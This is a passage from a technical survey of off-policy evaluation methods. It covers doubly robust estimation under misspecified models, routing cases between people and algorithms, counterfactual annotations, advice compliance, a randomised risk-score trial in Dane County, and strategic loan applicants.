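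In a simulation with 1,000 families, Rawat made the reward model wrong by giving every family the same benefit from a visit. The direct method then produced a policy of visiting every family, while the doubly robust method kept its regret low. Rawat made the behaviour model wrong by replacing each family's propensity with the overall visit rate, which harmed the weighting policy but not the doubly robust one. Even with both models wrong, the doubly robust method found thresholds close to the best ones. Rawat explains that the learner needs only the sign of the difference between visiting and not visiting, and an error can change the size of that difference without changing its sign.

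The behaviour model's error was also mild, which probably helped. At the first decision, the overall visit rate is 50%, and the model uses this as its estimate for every family, so the true probability of either action is at most twice the estimate. The correction therefore reduces the reward model's error for each action in every kind of family. In Kang and Schafer's design, the wrong behaviour model gave some cases propensities near zero, which could not happen here.

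Rawat's survey also includes a test of value estimation in which having two wrong models does make the estimates worse. Families move between five levels of functioning over 16 periods, and the analyst uses data from 500 families to estimate the value of a fixed visiting policy. These are the typical errors over 500 repetitions.

| Reward model | Behaviour model | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
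|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.21 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.21 | 86.68 | 6.42 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.41 | 86.68 | 7.86 |

The doubly robust estimate had no detectable bias when either model was right, but a bias of 1.71 when both were wrong. Its noise matters at least as much. With a right reward model and a wrong behaviour model, it was roughly unbiased in theory and in the simulation, but its typical error was 6.42 because it multiplies 16 weights together. The direct method was more accurate with a wrong reward model than the doubly robust method was with both models right. Someone who needs a single accurate estimate from long sequences of decisions may reasonably prefer the direct method, although its bias of 0.38 would not shrink with data from more families.

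### Planted errors and real ones

The error a researcher chooses to introduce determines which method it hurts. Robins and colleagues reversed a ranking of methods just by changing which outcomes were observed. Kang and Schafer disguised the same four variables in both models, while Rawat simplified each model separately and avoided extreme propensities. Simulations cannot show which of these two designs better resembles the errors in a hospital's models.

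The simulated records also contained everything that mattered, so these tests can't measure the damage from unobserved confounding.

Simulations also apply a fixed procedure to thousands of samples. Kang and Schafer acknowledge that a good analyst would instead notice an enormous weight and revise the behaviour model or cap the weight. They found that with 1,000 cases, replacing logistic regression with a method less sensitive to outliers nearly halved the error of weighting. They advise against deleting the cases with enormous weights, because treated patients who closely resemble untreated ones carry the best information about the untreated. In the real dieting study, though, they found no obvious way to use such cases in a weighted estimate, because each had too much influence.

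A hospital can't tell which row of these tables applies to it, because Kang and Schafer's wrong models passed the usual checks. It can check how large its weights are and whether the direct, weighting and doubly robust estimates agree. Robins and colleagues say that when the weights vary greatly, analysts usually can't tell from the data which estimator is better. They advise analysts either to give up estimating the whole-population average or to report how the answer changes across different reward models, behaviour models and estimators.

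## Tests on people's past decisions and on dividing cases between people and an algorithm

Real people are less regular than simulated doctors, who follow a researcher's formula, so their recorded choices are a harder test for a behaviour model. Most simulations also leave out the question of how to divide cases between people and an algorithm. A hospital that acquires an algorithm still has its doctors, and it may do best to let the algorithm decide some cases and the doctors decide the rest.

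The 2021 conference paper *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* posed the problem of dividing cases between people and an algorithm when the records contain a reward only for the action taken (*bandit feedback*). Earlier research on *learning to defer* had mostly dealt with classification, where the analyst knows the right answer for every training case. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into a family of methods in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*. The analyst uses people's past decisions to learn both an algorithmic policy and a router, which assigns each new case to a person or to that policy.

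### One objective for the policy and the router

Let $d(x)$ be the probability that the router sends a case to a person, and let $C(x)$ be the cost of that person's time. Gao and colleagues choose the policy $\pi$ and the router $d$ together, to maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[d(x_i)\,\big(r_i-C(x_i)\big)+\big(1-d(x_i)\big)\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i\Big].$$

The first term, the human part, uses the recorded rewards without adjustment, as in Gao and Yin's method. It therefore needs no behaviour model and stays correct despite unobserved confounding, as long as people keep deciding as they did before.

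The second term is inverse propensity weighting, so it needs ignorability and overlap. It also depends on the behaviour model, so an error in that model distorts the comparison between people and the algorithm. In the invented hospital, doctors cut the dose for 20% of severe patients, and 30% of severe patients recover after a cut. Suppose that 40% recover without one, so the doctors' average is 38%. If the behaviour model puts the chance of a cut at 10% instead of 20%, the weighted estimate of recovery after a cut is 60%. The router then sends all these patients to an algorithm that cuts every dose, and their recovery rate falls from 38% to 30%.

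Gao and colleagues give a reason to learn the policy and the router together, although the analyst can also learn the policy first and the router afterwards. Suppose the algorithm can separate cases only with a straight line, and no straight line suits all of them. An algorithm fitted to every case will be mediocre everywhere, and the router may then send every case to costly experts. If the policy and router are learned together, the algorithm can specialise in cases that a straight line handles well and leave the others to people.

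The objective has a weakness when the policy and router are very flexible. If a record has a reward of 1 and an estimated propensity of 0.5, sending it to a person counts as $1-C$, but an algorithm that repeats the recorded action counts as 2. If the reward is 0, the person counts as $-C$ and the algorithm as 0. A system that could treat every record separately would therefore never choose a person, however good the people were. As with any policy search, the remedies are to limit flexibility and to score the policy on records not used to train it.

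### From weighting to a doubly robust version

The 2023 objective contains no reward model, so nothing corrects it when the behaviour model is wrong. In November 2025, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and De-Arteaga revised the paper, and the new abstract claims that the method is "robust to misspecifications in both the human behavior and reward models". The following version is a derivation from the 2023 objective and the standard doubly robust formula, and the revision's own estimator may differ from it. The derivation replaces the weighted reward in the algorithmic part with a doubly robust score:

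$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[d(x_i)\big(r_i-C(x_i)\big)+\big(1-d(x_i)\big)\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\hat r(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The human part has not changed and contributes no model error. If the analyst fitted both models on other records, the bias for a fixed policy and router is

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\big(1-d(x)\big)\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\Delta(x,a)\,\delta(x,a)\Big],$$

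where $\Delta$ is the reward model's error and $\delta$ the relative error in the propensity, as before. Errors in cases that go to people do no harm. Even when both models are wrong, the router chooses wrongly in a given kind of case only if the bias there exceeds the true difference between the algorithm's reward and the people's reward net of cost. In the hospital, a correct reward model would restore the estimate for a cut to 30% despite the wrong propensity. The algorithm would then keep the dose unchanged and achieve 40%, two points more than the doctors.

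Like the classical guarantee, this protection covers only errors in the model of how people chose in the past. People may choose differently once the router sends them only the difficult cases.

### Rewards on tasks with real and simulated people

Like Dudík and colleagues, Gao and colleagues turned labelling tasks into decisions, but they took the recorded labels from real or simulated people instead of drawing them at random. In the main tests, the reward was 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Because the researchers knew all the true labels, they could score any division of cases between people and the algorithm.

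In the main test with real people, five crowd workers judged whether passages from biomedical journals were scientific. The researchers held out 30% of the 1,000 items for testing in each of five random splits. They estimated the workers' propensities with a random forest. The table gives the total reward on 300 test items, after subtracting the cost of human decisions. "People" means a worker picked at random for each item.

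| Cost per human decision | People | Algorithm | Policy first, then router | Policy and router together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
| 0.10 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
| 0.30 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |
| 0.50 | 100.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 231.2 |

Dividing the cases helps at intermediate costs. At a cost of 0.10, the jointly trained system was significantly better than both the people and the algorithm. At 0.05, where Gao and colleagues present their main result, it was significantly better than the algorithm but not than the people. At the lowest and highest costs, it matched the better of the two.

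Two results suggest that training did not always find the best division. The joint system scored higher when people cost 0.10 than when they cost 0.05, although any given division earns at least as much when people cost less. That difference is small enough to be noise. Stronger evidence comes from the two-stage system, which scored 231.5 when people cost nothing, although sending every case to people would have scored 250.3. A likely explanation is that the same records were used to train the policy and then to score it for the router, which made the algorithm look better than it was. Cross-fitting is meant to prevent this kind of error.

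Gao and colleagues also used a second crowd-labelled data set, MLC, and two data sets with simulated people, Scene (2,407 pictures) and TMC (28,596 texts). They simulated people in two ways. In one, a classifier trained on 30% of the data made the human choices, so some cases were harder for it than others. In the other, three simulated experts chose correctly with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, regardless of the case. Each human decision in these simulations had a cost of 0.3.

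| Data and people | People | Algorithm | Policy first, then router | Policy and router together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, classifier as people | 341 | 376 | 379 | 423 |
| Scene, random errors | 295 | 358 | 365 | 392 |
| TMC, classifier as people | 4,920 | 5,544 | 5,643 | 5,736 |
| TMC, random errors | 3,435 | 4,438 | 4,362 | 4,514 |
| MLC, 18 real workers | 54 | 67 | 77 | 79 |

The joint system was significantly better than people in all five rows. It was significantly better than the algorithm on Scene and MLC, but not on TMC. Its advantage over the algorithm also shrank as the algorithm improved. On MLC, it gained 10.8 over a neural network with two hidden units and 8.7 over one with eight. Most of these networks were small, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of what people would add to a much stronger model.

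The 2023 tests show that dividing cases between people and an algorithm can work with a behaviour model estimated from real choices. They did not include a reward model, and nobody deliberately made the behaviour model wrong, so they provide no evidence about the robustness claimed in 2025. According to the abstract, the revised method did significantly better than people or algorithms alone, with both synthetic and real human responses.

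The abstract also reports substantial improvements from sending only a small fraction of cases to people. In the 2023 results for the biomedical passages, by contrast, the router sent nothing to people once they were expensive enough. A small fraction can be enough if people's advantage is concentrated in a few cases. Suppose people do 40 points better than the algorithm on a tenth of cases and no better on the rest. Sending them only that tenth captures the whole gain, an average of four points per case, at a tenth of the cost of having people decide everything.

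### Choosing among several experts

If people differ in skill, the router can also choose who decides. Let $d(h\mid x)$ be the probability of sending a case to expert $h$, and $d(\text{alg}\mid x)$ the probability of sending it to the algorithm. The records contain each expert's results only for the cases that expert handled, so the human part now needs weights too:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\frac{d(h_i\mid x_i)}{\hat g(h_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-C_{h_i}(x_i)\big)+d(\text{alg}\mid x_i)\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i,h_i)}\,r_i\Big].$$

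Here $\hat g(h\mid x)$ estimates how often cases like $x$ went to expert $h$ in the past. The preprint's formula also has $\hat g$ in the denominator of the algorithmic part, which with $K$ experts would count the algorithm's reward $K$ times on average. The experiments probably did not use this formula. With five workers, it would have overwhelmingly favoured the algorithm, but the router still sent passages to four of them.

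The human part has thus lost its main advantage, that it needed no model. It is now correct only if no unrecorded information affected which expert got each case. If a senior nurse sends the patients who look worst to the most experienced cardiologist, and nobody records how they looked, the cardiologist's results will seem poor and the router will learn to send her fewer patients. Gao and colleagues assigned cases to experts at random in their experiments, so this condition held by design.

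On the biomedical passages, choosing among workers instead of picking one at random raised the total reward from 250.3 to 270.4 at zero cost, from 237.5 to 257.3 at a cost of 0.05, and from 239.7 to 245.2 at 0.10. All three gains were significant. The router never used the fifth worker, who was right only 64% of the time. However, sending every item to the second worker, who was right 93% of the time, would have produced higher total rewards of about 279, 264 and 249 at the same three costs. That is a somewhat demanding comparison, because with only about 140 training records per worker it is hard to distinguish 93% accuracy from the 90% and 89% of two others. Still, the gain over a randomly chosen worker came largely from avoiding a bad one, which doesn't require a neural network.

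A router that sends cases to the best expert may overload that person. Gao and colleagues suggest raising the cost assigned to a busy expert, so that the router sends cases to others when the loss from doing so is small. They leave open how to treat a new expert with no record.

### Actions that experts never take

An airline's customer service specialist may never offer double the fare to a passenger with a short delay. Overlap then fails, and Gao and colleagues fill in the missing reward by assuming that the experts are right. Their method covers decisions between two actions, each with either a high or a low reward. If people always take the same action in some kind of case, the method gives the other action the low reward, $r_{\text{low}}$. The algorithmic part for such a case becomes

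$$\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,r_i+\pi(a'\mid x_i)\,r_{\text{low}},$$

where $a'$ is the action that nobody took.

Suppose the experts are consistently wrong in a set of cases $B$. Gao and colleagues prove that, with correct propensities elsewhere, the bias in a policy's estimated value is

$$-(r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}})\;\mathbb E_x\big[\pi(a'\mid x)\,\mathbf 1\{x\in B\}\big].$$

The method therefore undervalues a policy that departs from the experts where they are wrong, by at most the average reward the experts lose there. The algorithm still incurs this whole loss, because the filled-in reward can never make a departure from the experts look better, and so the algorithm learns to copy their unanimous mistakes. More records do not reduce the loss. The method amounts to a pessimistic learner that gives untried actions the lowest possible reward.

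The benefit also depends on the reward scale. Plain weighting already gives untried actions a reward of zero, so filling in a low reward of zero changes nothing if the estimated propensity of the experts' action is one. The method helps when a wrong choice has a negative reward, because zero is then too high. The experiments in this part of the preprint gave wrong choices negative rewards.

In a simulation with 10,000 test cases, experts always made the best choice in 20% of cases and chose imperfectly in the rest. Filling in the missing rewards raised the joint system's total reward from 131 to 1,723. When the experts were wrong in half of the cases where they were consistent, the total was 608 with the rewards filled in and −207 without. An analyst who somewhat distrusts the experts may therefore still gain from filling in rewards, at least if weighting would otherwise favour untried actions.

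Two data sets made it possible to check whether people are right when they label consistently. CIFAR-10H contains about 511,000 labels that 2,571 people gave to 10,000 small pictures. The average reward was 0.9995 out of 1 on the 4,308 pictures where people almost always chose the same label, and 0.24 where the favoured label had a propensity between 0.6 and 0.7. The other data set has 1,471 Twitter posts that people labelled according to whether they were hateful or offensive. The average reward was 0.478 out of 0.5 for the 463 posts labelled most consistently and 0.038 for those labelled least consistently.

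This is good evidence for labelling, where agreement between people is closely tied to the truth. For offensive posts, the evidence is partly circular because people also supplied the "true" labels, which Gao and colleagues themselves call questionable. Doctors may be unanimous for reasons that don't make the untried treatment worse, such as a guideline, fear of a lawsuit or habit.

Filling in rewards improved the results on both data sets, but dividing cases added little. With 70% of the pictures used for training, the algorithm's total rose from 2,780 to 2,808 out of 3,000, and the joint system with filled-in rewards reached 2,819. With half the posts used for training, the algorithm's total rose from 92 to 152, but the joint system reached only 146. The preprint gives people alone a total of 36 on these posts, which is hard to reconcile with its breakdown by consistency. That breakdown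 implies an average reward of about 0.29 per post, or more than 200 on the test half. If people do that well, sending them every post at no cost would have beaten all the systems.

### Cases unlike those in the records

A new population may contain patients unlike those used to train the algorithm and the router. Gao and colleagues add a detector that compares each new case with the training records and sends unusual ones directly to a person, on the assumption that people handle unfamiliar cases better than algorithms do. They set the threshold for "unusual" using a small set of records from after the change, so the method can't rely entirely on old data.

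In one test, the algorithm learned to read handwritten digits and was then tested on house numbers in street photographs. It read less than a tenth of the house numbers correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. With human decisions costing 0.05, the ordinary joint system earned 19,912, while people alone earned 43,066. With the detector, the joint system also earned 43,066, because it sent every picture to people. The researchers simulated these people and gave them the same accuracy on both kinds of picture, so the test did not check the assumption that people stay accurate when the pictures change.

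A test with real people used the biomedical passages, which the researchers split so that the training and test items differed. With 30% of the passages used for training, people earned 425, the algorithm 347 and the ordinary joint system 327, so routing cases between them did worse than using either alone. With the detector, the system again sent everything to people and earned 425. The detector worked as a safeguard, but the algorithm contributed nothing in either test. In a further simulation where the algorithm did better than people even after a large shift, the detector's gains were not statistically significant.

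Whether people handle unfamiliar cases better than an algorithm depends on the task. A doctor who has never seen a rare drug interaction may handle it as badly as the algorithm. A hospital can check this by comparing its doctors' past results on common and unusual patients, although it will have few records of unusual patients.

### Asking experts to guess the missing rewards

An analyst can ask someone what an untaken action would have achieved, rather than assume that it was bad. In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) study how to use such guesses, which they call *counterfactual annotations*, when the guesses may be wrong. They estimate the value of a given policy, and do not learn a policy or divide cases between people and an algorithm.

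Treating the annotations as additional records is a poor idea even when they are perfect, because annotated patients then count more than once, which changes the mix of patients. In a test with two kinds of case and perfect annotations, this approach had a typical error of 0.317, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary doubly robust estimator without annotations.

Mandyam and colleagues compare using the guesses in the reward model, in the weighted correction, or in both parts of the doubly robust formula. If the guesses go only into the reward model, the analyst fits $\hat r$ to real rewards and guesses together, but the formula stays the same and the correction still uses only real rewards. With correct propensities and overlap, bad guesses therefore add noise but no bias, as any other bad reward model would.

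When the correction uses the guesses, no other part of the estimate corrects their errors. In the simplest case, there are two actions, experts guess the reward of every untaken action, and real and guessed rewards get equal weight. The estimated reward of an action is then an average over all patients, using real rewards for those who had it and guesses for those who did not. Doctors in the invented hospital cut the dose for 20% of severe patients, of whom 30% recovered. If experts guess 40% for the others, the estimate is 38%, and eight of the ten points of the experts' error remain. Using the guesses in the reward model as well does not reduce this bias.

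| Where the guesses go | Estimate for a dose cut, true value 30% |
|---|---|
| Reward model only | 30% |
| Correction only | 38% |
| Both | 38% |

Experiments agreed with the theory. Mandyam and colleagues used 200 records from HeartSteps, a simulation of a phone app that either sends a prompt to exercise or does nothing. Each record included a guess at the reward for the action not taken, and the researchers varied how biased and how noisy these guesses were. Bias mattered much more than noise. The error of the two estimators that use the guesses in the correction grew with the bias, while the error of the one that uses them only in the reward model hardly changed.

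The second simulation concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with eight combinations of treatments. Here the researchers also used a reward model of the wrong form. Using the guesses only in the reward model gave the lowest error or close to it. It came close even to a competitor that had a correct reward model and was chosen with knowledge of how good the guesses were.

The hospital test used intensive-care and other inpatient records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from Boston. Patients received one of five potassium doses by drip, and the reward was 1 if their blood potassium was in the normal range two hours later. Mandyam and colleagues used records of patients without kidney disease to estimate the value of the dosing policy doctors used for patients with it. The guesses came from OpenAI's language model o1, not from doctors. With 100 guesses, the estimator that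 used them only in the reward model had the lowest error of all the methods, and adding more guesses did not raise its error.

The comparison is flawed because the researchers took the average reward among the kidney patients as the policy's true value. Diseased kidneys clear potassium poorly, so the same dose can have a different result in these patients than in patients with healthy kidneys. An estimator could correctly estimate the policy's value for patients with healthy kidneys and still not match that average. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the estimator recovers a policy's true value.

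Mandyam and colleagues use "doubly robust" in an unusual sense. They want protection against errors in the annotations and in the reward model, and they assume that the propensities are known. In the classical sense, both are errors in the reward model, and a doubly robust estimator already protects against those when the propensities are known. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate propensities bias all three estimators, and in one test the error grew as they shifted the estimated propensities away from the true ones.

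The bias formula qualifies that warning, because it shows that accurate annotations protect against errors in the behaviour model, while inaccurate ones do not. Suppose the correct value is 30%, and the model puts the propensity of a dose cut at 10% instead of 20%. If the annotated reward model predicts 40%, the estimate is $40+2\times(30-40)=20\%$, which is ten points too low. If accurate annotations had led the reward model to predict 30%, the estimate would be right despite the wrong propensity. In the hospital test, the researchers had to estimate the propensities too, so its good result does not depend on ideal weights.

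The method helps least when a treatment has never been tried, which is when help is most needed. Mandyam and colleagues introduce annotations with the example of a hospital that has never prescribed a new drug, but their proof of unbiasedness requires overlap. Without any past prescriptions, the estimate for those patients is only as accurate as the annotations.

### Learning the division on live cases

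More recent methods avoid the behaviour model by experimenting with how cases are divided. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) studies decisions that match patients to options, where the algorithm leaves some number of patients, $b$, to people. A trial-and-error procedure called UCB1 tries different values of $b$ and observes the total reward, favouring values that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Among moderately skilled participants, the combination did better than either people or the algorithm alone, but the most skilled participants did better alone than with the algorithm.

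*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) proposes sharing each decision between an AI agent and a person, rather than dividing the cases between them. The agent removes some of the possible actions, and the person picks from the rest. One parameter controls how many actions remain. The paper proves that a small change in this parameter changes the average reward by at most a proportionately small amount, so a search procedure can learn about many settings from a few trials. Its regret relative to the best setting then grows more slowly than the number of trials.

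These procedures measure the combined system's results directly, so they need neither propensities nor a reward model. But real cases must go through bad settings during the search, which a hospital may not accept. Using past records avoids this, but those records come from people deciding without the system. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) contrasts routing with the more common arrangement in which a person sees the model's prediction and may follow or ignore it, depending on how well the model seems to perform.

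## Studies of how people respond to a new policy

A hospital may know exactly how often its doctors cut the diuretic dose but not how they would respond to on-screen advice to cut it. In the invented hospital, doctors cut the dose for 80% of mild patients. Suppose that 60% of these patients recover after a cut and 50% without one, so 58% recover now. If the hospital starts to recommend a cut for all of them, doctors might cut every dose, which would raise recovery to 60%. They might also carry on as before, which would leave it at 58%, or, if the advice annoys them, cut only 60% of doses, which would lower it to 56%. Even a perfect behaviour model can't be used to predict which will happen, because no doctor in the old records had received advice.

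Lending has a further complication, because applicants may change their behaviour in response to the policy. If a bank starts to favour applicants with little card debt, some people will pay off their cards before they apply, so the new applications will differ from those in the bank's files.

### Advice that people may ignore

Let $z$ be the recommendation and let $\rho(a\mid x,z)$ be the probability that the person takes action $a$ after receiving it. The value of a recommendation policy is

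$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\sum_a \rho(a\mid x,z)\,r(x,a)\Big].$$

The response model is an estimate of $\rho$. If people always comply, the formula reduces to the ordinary value of a policy.

Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, studies policies of this kind, in which a planner controls a reminder or recommendation but someone else decides whether to act on it. With two actions, the gain from recommending action 1 in context $x$ is

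$$s(x)=\big[\rho(1\mid x,1)-\rho(1\mid x,0)\big]\,\big[r(x,1)-r(x,0)\big],$$

which is the change in behaviour multiplied by the effect of the action. If the advice raises the share of mild patients whose dose is cut from 80% to 90%, and a cut improves recovery by 10 points, the advice is worth one point. Zhou proves that a planner who can send only a limited number of reminders should send them to the people with the highest positive $s(x)$. Someone who would benefit greatly but never responds to reminders gets none.

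The formula assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the action. A warning that also prompts the doctor to order an extra blood test would violate this assumption.

### Treating the recommendation as the action

Athey and Wager suggest evaluating the offer of a drug instead of the drug itself in drug trials, and the same approach works for advice. If a researcher has randomised the recommendations, the recommendation replaces the action in the doubly robust formula, and the reward is the outcome that followed, whether or not the doctor complied. This is called an *intention-to-treat* analysis. It needs no response model, and the doctors' reasons for following or ignoring the advice don't matter, even if the chart doesn't record them.

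Zhou's doubly robust estimator keeps the response model $\hat\rho$ and the reward model $\hat r$ separate, but adding up its terms over the actions gives the usual formula, with

$$\hat g(x,z)=\sum_a\hat\rho(a\mid x,z)\,\hat r(x,a)$$

as the predicted reward of recommendation $z$. An error in $\hat\rho$ is therefore just one more error in a reward model, and randomised recommendations protect against it. If the analyst has to estimate how past recommendations depended on the context and gets this wrong, $\hat g$ has to be right, which generally requires both of its parts to be right.

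As with drug trials, people's responses may change over time. Doctors may come to trust a system that has worked well for them, or stop reading its messages if there are too many. Zhou assumes that responses stay the same, and says her method is therefore most suitable for small changes to existing recommendations.

Her first data set comes from a trial of text-message reminders in San Francisco. Households on SNAP, the American food assistance programme, must complete an interview each year to keep their benefits. The reminder is the recommendation, the interview is the action, and the next year's benefits are the reward. Among the people a targeting rule would select, the estimated benefit of the interview was similar for white and non-white recipients, but the reminder increased attendance less among non-white recipients. People who stood to gain more also tended to respond more to the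 reminder, with a rank correlation of 0.68 for white recipients and 0.45 for non-white recipients.

An intention-to-treat analysis alone would have shown that non-white recipients gained less from reminders, but not why. Separating the two effects suggests that the agency should improve its outreach, for example to people who don't speak English. Separating them requires an extra assumption, though, because the trial did not randomise interview attendance. A recipient who has found a job may skip the interview and would have lost the benefits anyway, which makes the interview look more useful than it is. This error would distort the explanation of the gap but not the estimated effect of the reminder.

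### When the same cases always get the same advice

Many systems always give the same advice for the same record, so there is no overlap between recommendations. Zhou's second data set comes from such a system. In Cook County, Illinois, a table of risk scores determines whether the court receives a recommendation to release a defendant under supervision, with electronic monitoring. Judges often depart from the recommendation, so the records contain both supervised and unsupervised defendants with similar scores. An analyst can therefore estimate the effect of supervision if the records also contain whatever else influenced the judges. The only remaining unknown is how judges would respond to a recommendation that was never made for such defendants.

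Zhou puts bounds on that response. Suppose a hospital's system has never recommended a dose cut for certain patients, but doctors cut the dose for some of them anyway, and recorded recovery rates are 60% with a cut and 50% without. If the analyst assumes that doctors would follow new advice to cut in 20% to 60% of cases, the recovery rate would be between 52% and 56%. An analyst who could not separate the response from the reward would have to bound the recovery rate itself, and those bounds would usually be much wider.

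For Cook County, Zhou assumed that a recommendation never makes supervision less likely and that responses change only gradually from one score to the next. She searched for better tables of recommendations, counting a missed court date as five times as bad as supervision and keeping the share of defendants recommended for supervision at about 18%. Under worst-case responses, the gap in supervision rates between groups fell from 5.7 percentage points to 2.5, or to 2.6 when she allowed for a small amount of unobserved confounding. These results are calculated, since no court has used the new tables. The analysis also covers only released defendants, although the recommendation may have influenced who was released.

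### Advice that people follow only some of the time

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study a sequence of decisions in which a person sometimes follows an algorithm and sometimes keeps to their old policy. This partial compliance can change what the algorithm should recommend. In an invented example, a strong two-day treatment cures 90% of patients if the doctor follows the advice on both days, but only 20% if the doctor skips the second day. The doctor's usual treatment cures 60%. The strong treatment is best if doctors always comply. If they decide independently each day and comply half the time, it cures 55% of the patients who start it, so the algorithm should recommend the usual treatment.

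The compliance rate matters here because the second decision can undo the first. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a special case without this problem. If the doctor chooses once, with probability $\theta$, to follow the algorithm throughout, and otherwise keeps to the old policy throughout, the expected reward is

$$\theta\,V(\pi_{\text{alg}})+(1-\theta)\,V(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

The policy with the highest value is then also the best advice for any positive $\theta$. If the hospital estimates $\theta$ wrongly, it will misjudge how much it will gain, but not what to recommend. In the example, the strong treatment is worth recommending even to doctors who rarely comply. If they instead decide each day separately, the treatment is worth recommending only when they comply more than 57% of the time.

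### Judges who saw a risk score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of advice to judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge releases an arrested person either on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or on condition of *cash bail*. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the person's risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. For each hearing, the researchers decided at random, with probability one half, whether the judge saw the scores and the recommendation.

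Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not see it. The percentages below follow from the counts they report.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail, where the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail, where the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
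| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

An analyst who assumed full compliance would have predicted cash bail in about 35% of the cases with a visible recommendation. A behaviour model fitted to the cases without one would have predicted the overall rate almost perfectly, but only because its errors cancelled. Its predictions would have been about eight percentage points too low where the formula recommended cash bail and three points too high where the formula recommended a signature bond.

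To find out whether the advice improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of error. One is a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves. The other is cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this second error directly, but randomisation lets an analyst calculate how much its rate differs between the two groups. Suppose that 75 of every 100 arrested people would behave on a signature bond, whether or not the judge sees the score. If judges give a signature bond to 60 of those 75 without the score and 62 with it, unnecessary cash bail falls from 15 to 13. The analyst can calculate this fall of two from the 60 and the 62, without knowing the 75.

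The estimator is the doubly robust formula with "show the score" as the action and a propensity of 0.5. Its reward model combines a model of the judge's decision with a model of how people behave on a signature bond. Showing judges the score made no statistically significant difference to the overall error rate or to either kind of error, and the estimates were fairly precise.

The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds for that scenario. When the judge and the formula agree, they make the same errors. When the judge chose a signature bond against the recommendation, the person's later conduct is on record. The outcome is unknown only when the judge imposed cash bail and the formula would not have, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases with a hidden recommendation.

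The bounds can still show whether the formula makes more errors than the judge, as a rough calculation illustrates. In 195 of the 943 cases, the formula recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond. Suppose that 20 of these people went on to commit a violent crime, twice the rate in the whole sample. Following the formula would have avoided 20 errors and added 175, a net increase of 155. Even if the formula was right in all 89 unknown cases, it would have made 66 more errors than the judge.

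The bounds showed that the formula alone would impose unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher when the outcome was violent crime. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge if unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times as much as a violent crime. The evidence did not favour the formula at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, received the same facts about each person and also recommended too much cash bail, though this is weak evidence about newer models.

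Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the trial to learn when judges should see the score. The best rule showed the score only for people with a violence warning and relatively high scores on the other two risks, and reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

The data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, from a single county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. They also count cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the misbehaviour. Still, the small effect is in line with Dyevre's research review, *Man and machine* (2026), which concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

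### Applicants who adapt to the rule

A bank can randomise its decisions on the applications it receives, but the data won't show which applications it would receive under a different rule. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the value of a new policy from one round of past applications.

Vo and colleagues assume that the bank keeps its rule private, receives an application and, if it refuses, suggests at least two changes, each with its probability of approval. The applicant makes one of these changes and reapplies, or changes nothing. The bank therefore knows the original application, the options and the choice. The method depends on this information. If the bank published its rule, it would see only applications that people had already adapted. Two applicants who started with very different debts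 might submit the same form, and the bank couldn't tell how either would react to another rule.

Each choice reveals something about how costly the applicant finds it to change. Vo and colleagues assume that an applicant picks the option with the highest value of

$$\pi(x')-\alpha\,d(x',x),$$

where $\pi(x')$ is the probability of approval with application $x'$, and $d(x',x)$ is the effort needed to get there from the original $x$. The bank knows $d$, which is the same for everybody. The number $\alpha$ measures how much the effort bothers a particular person, and the bank doesn't know it.

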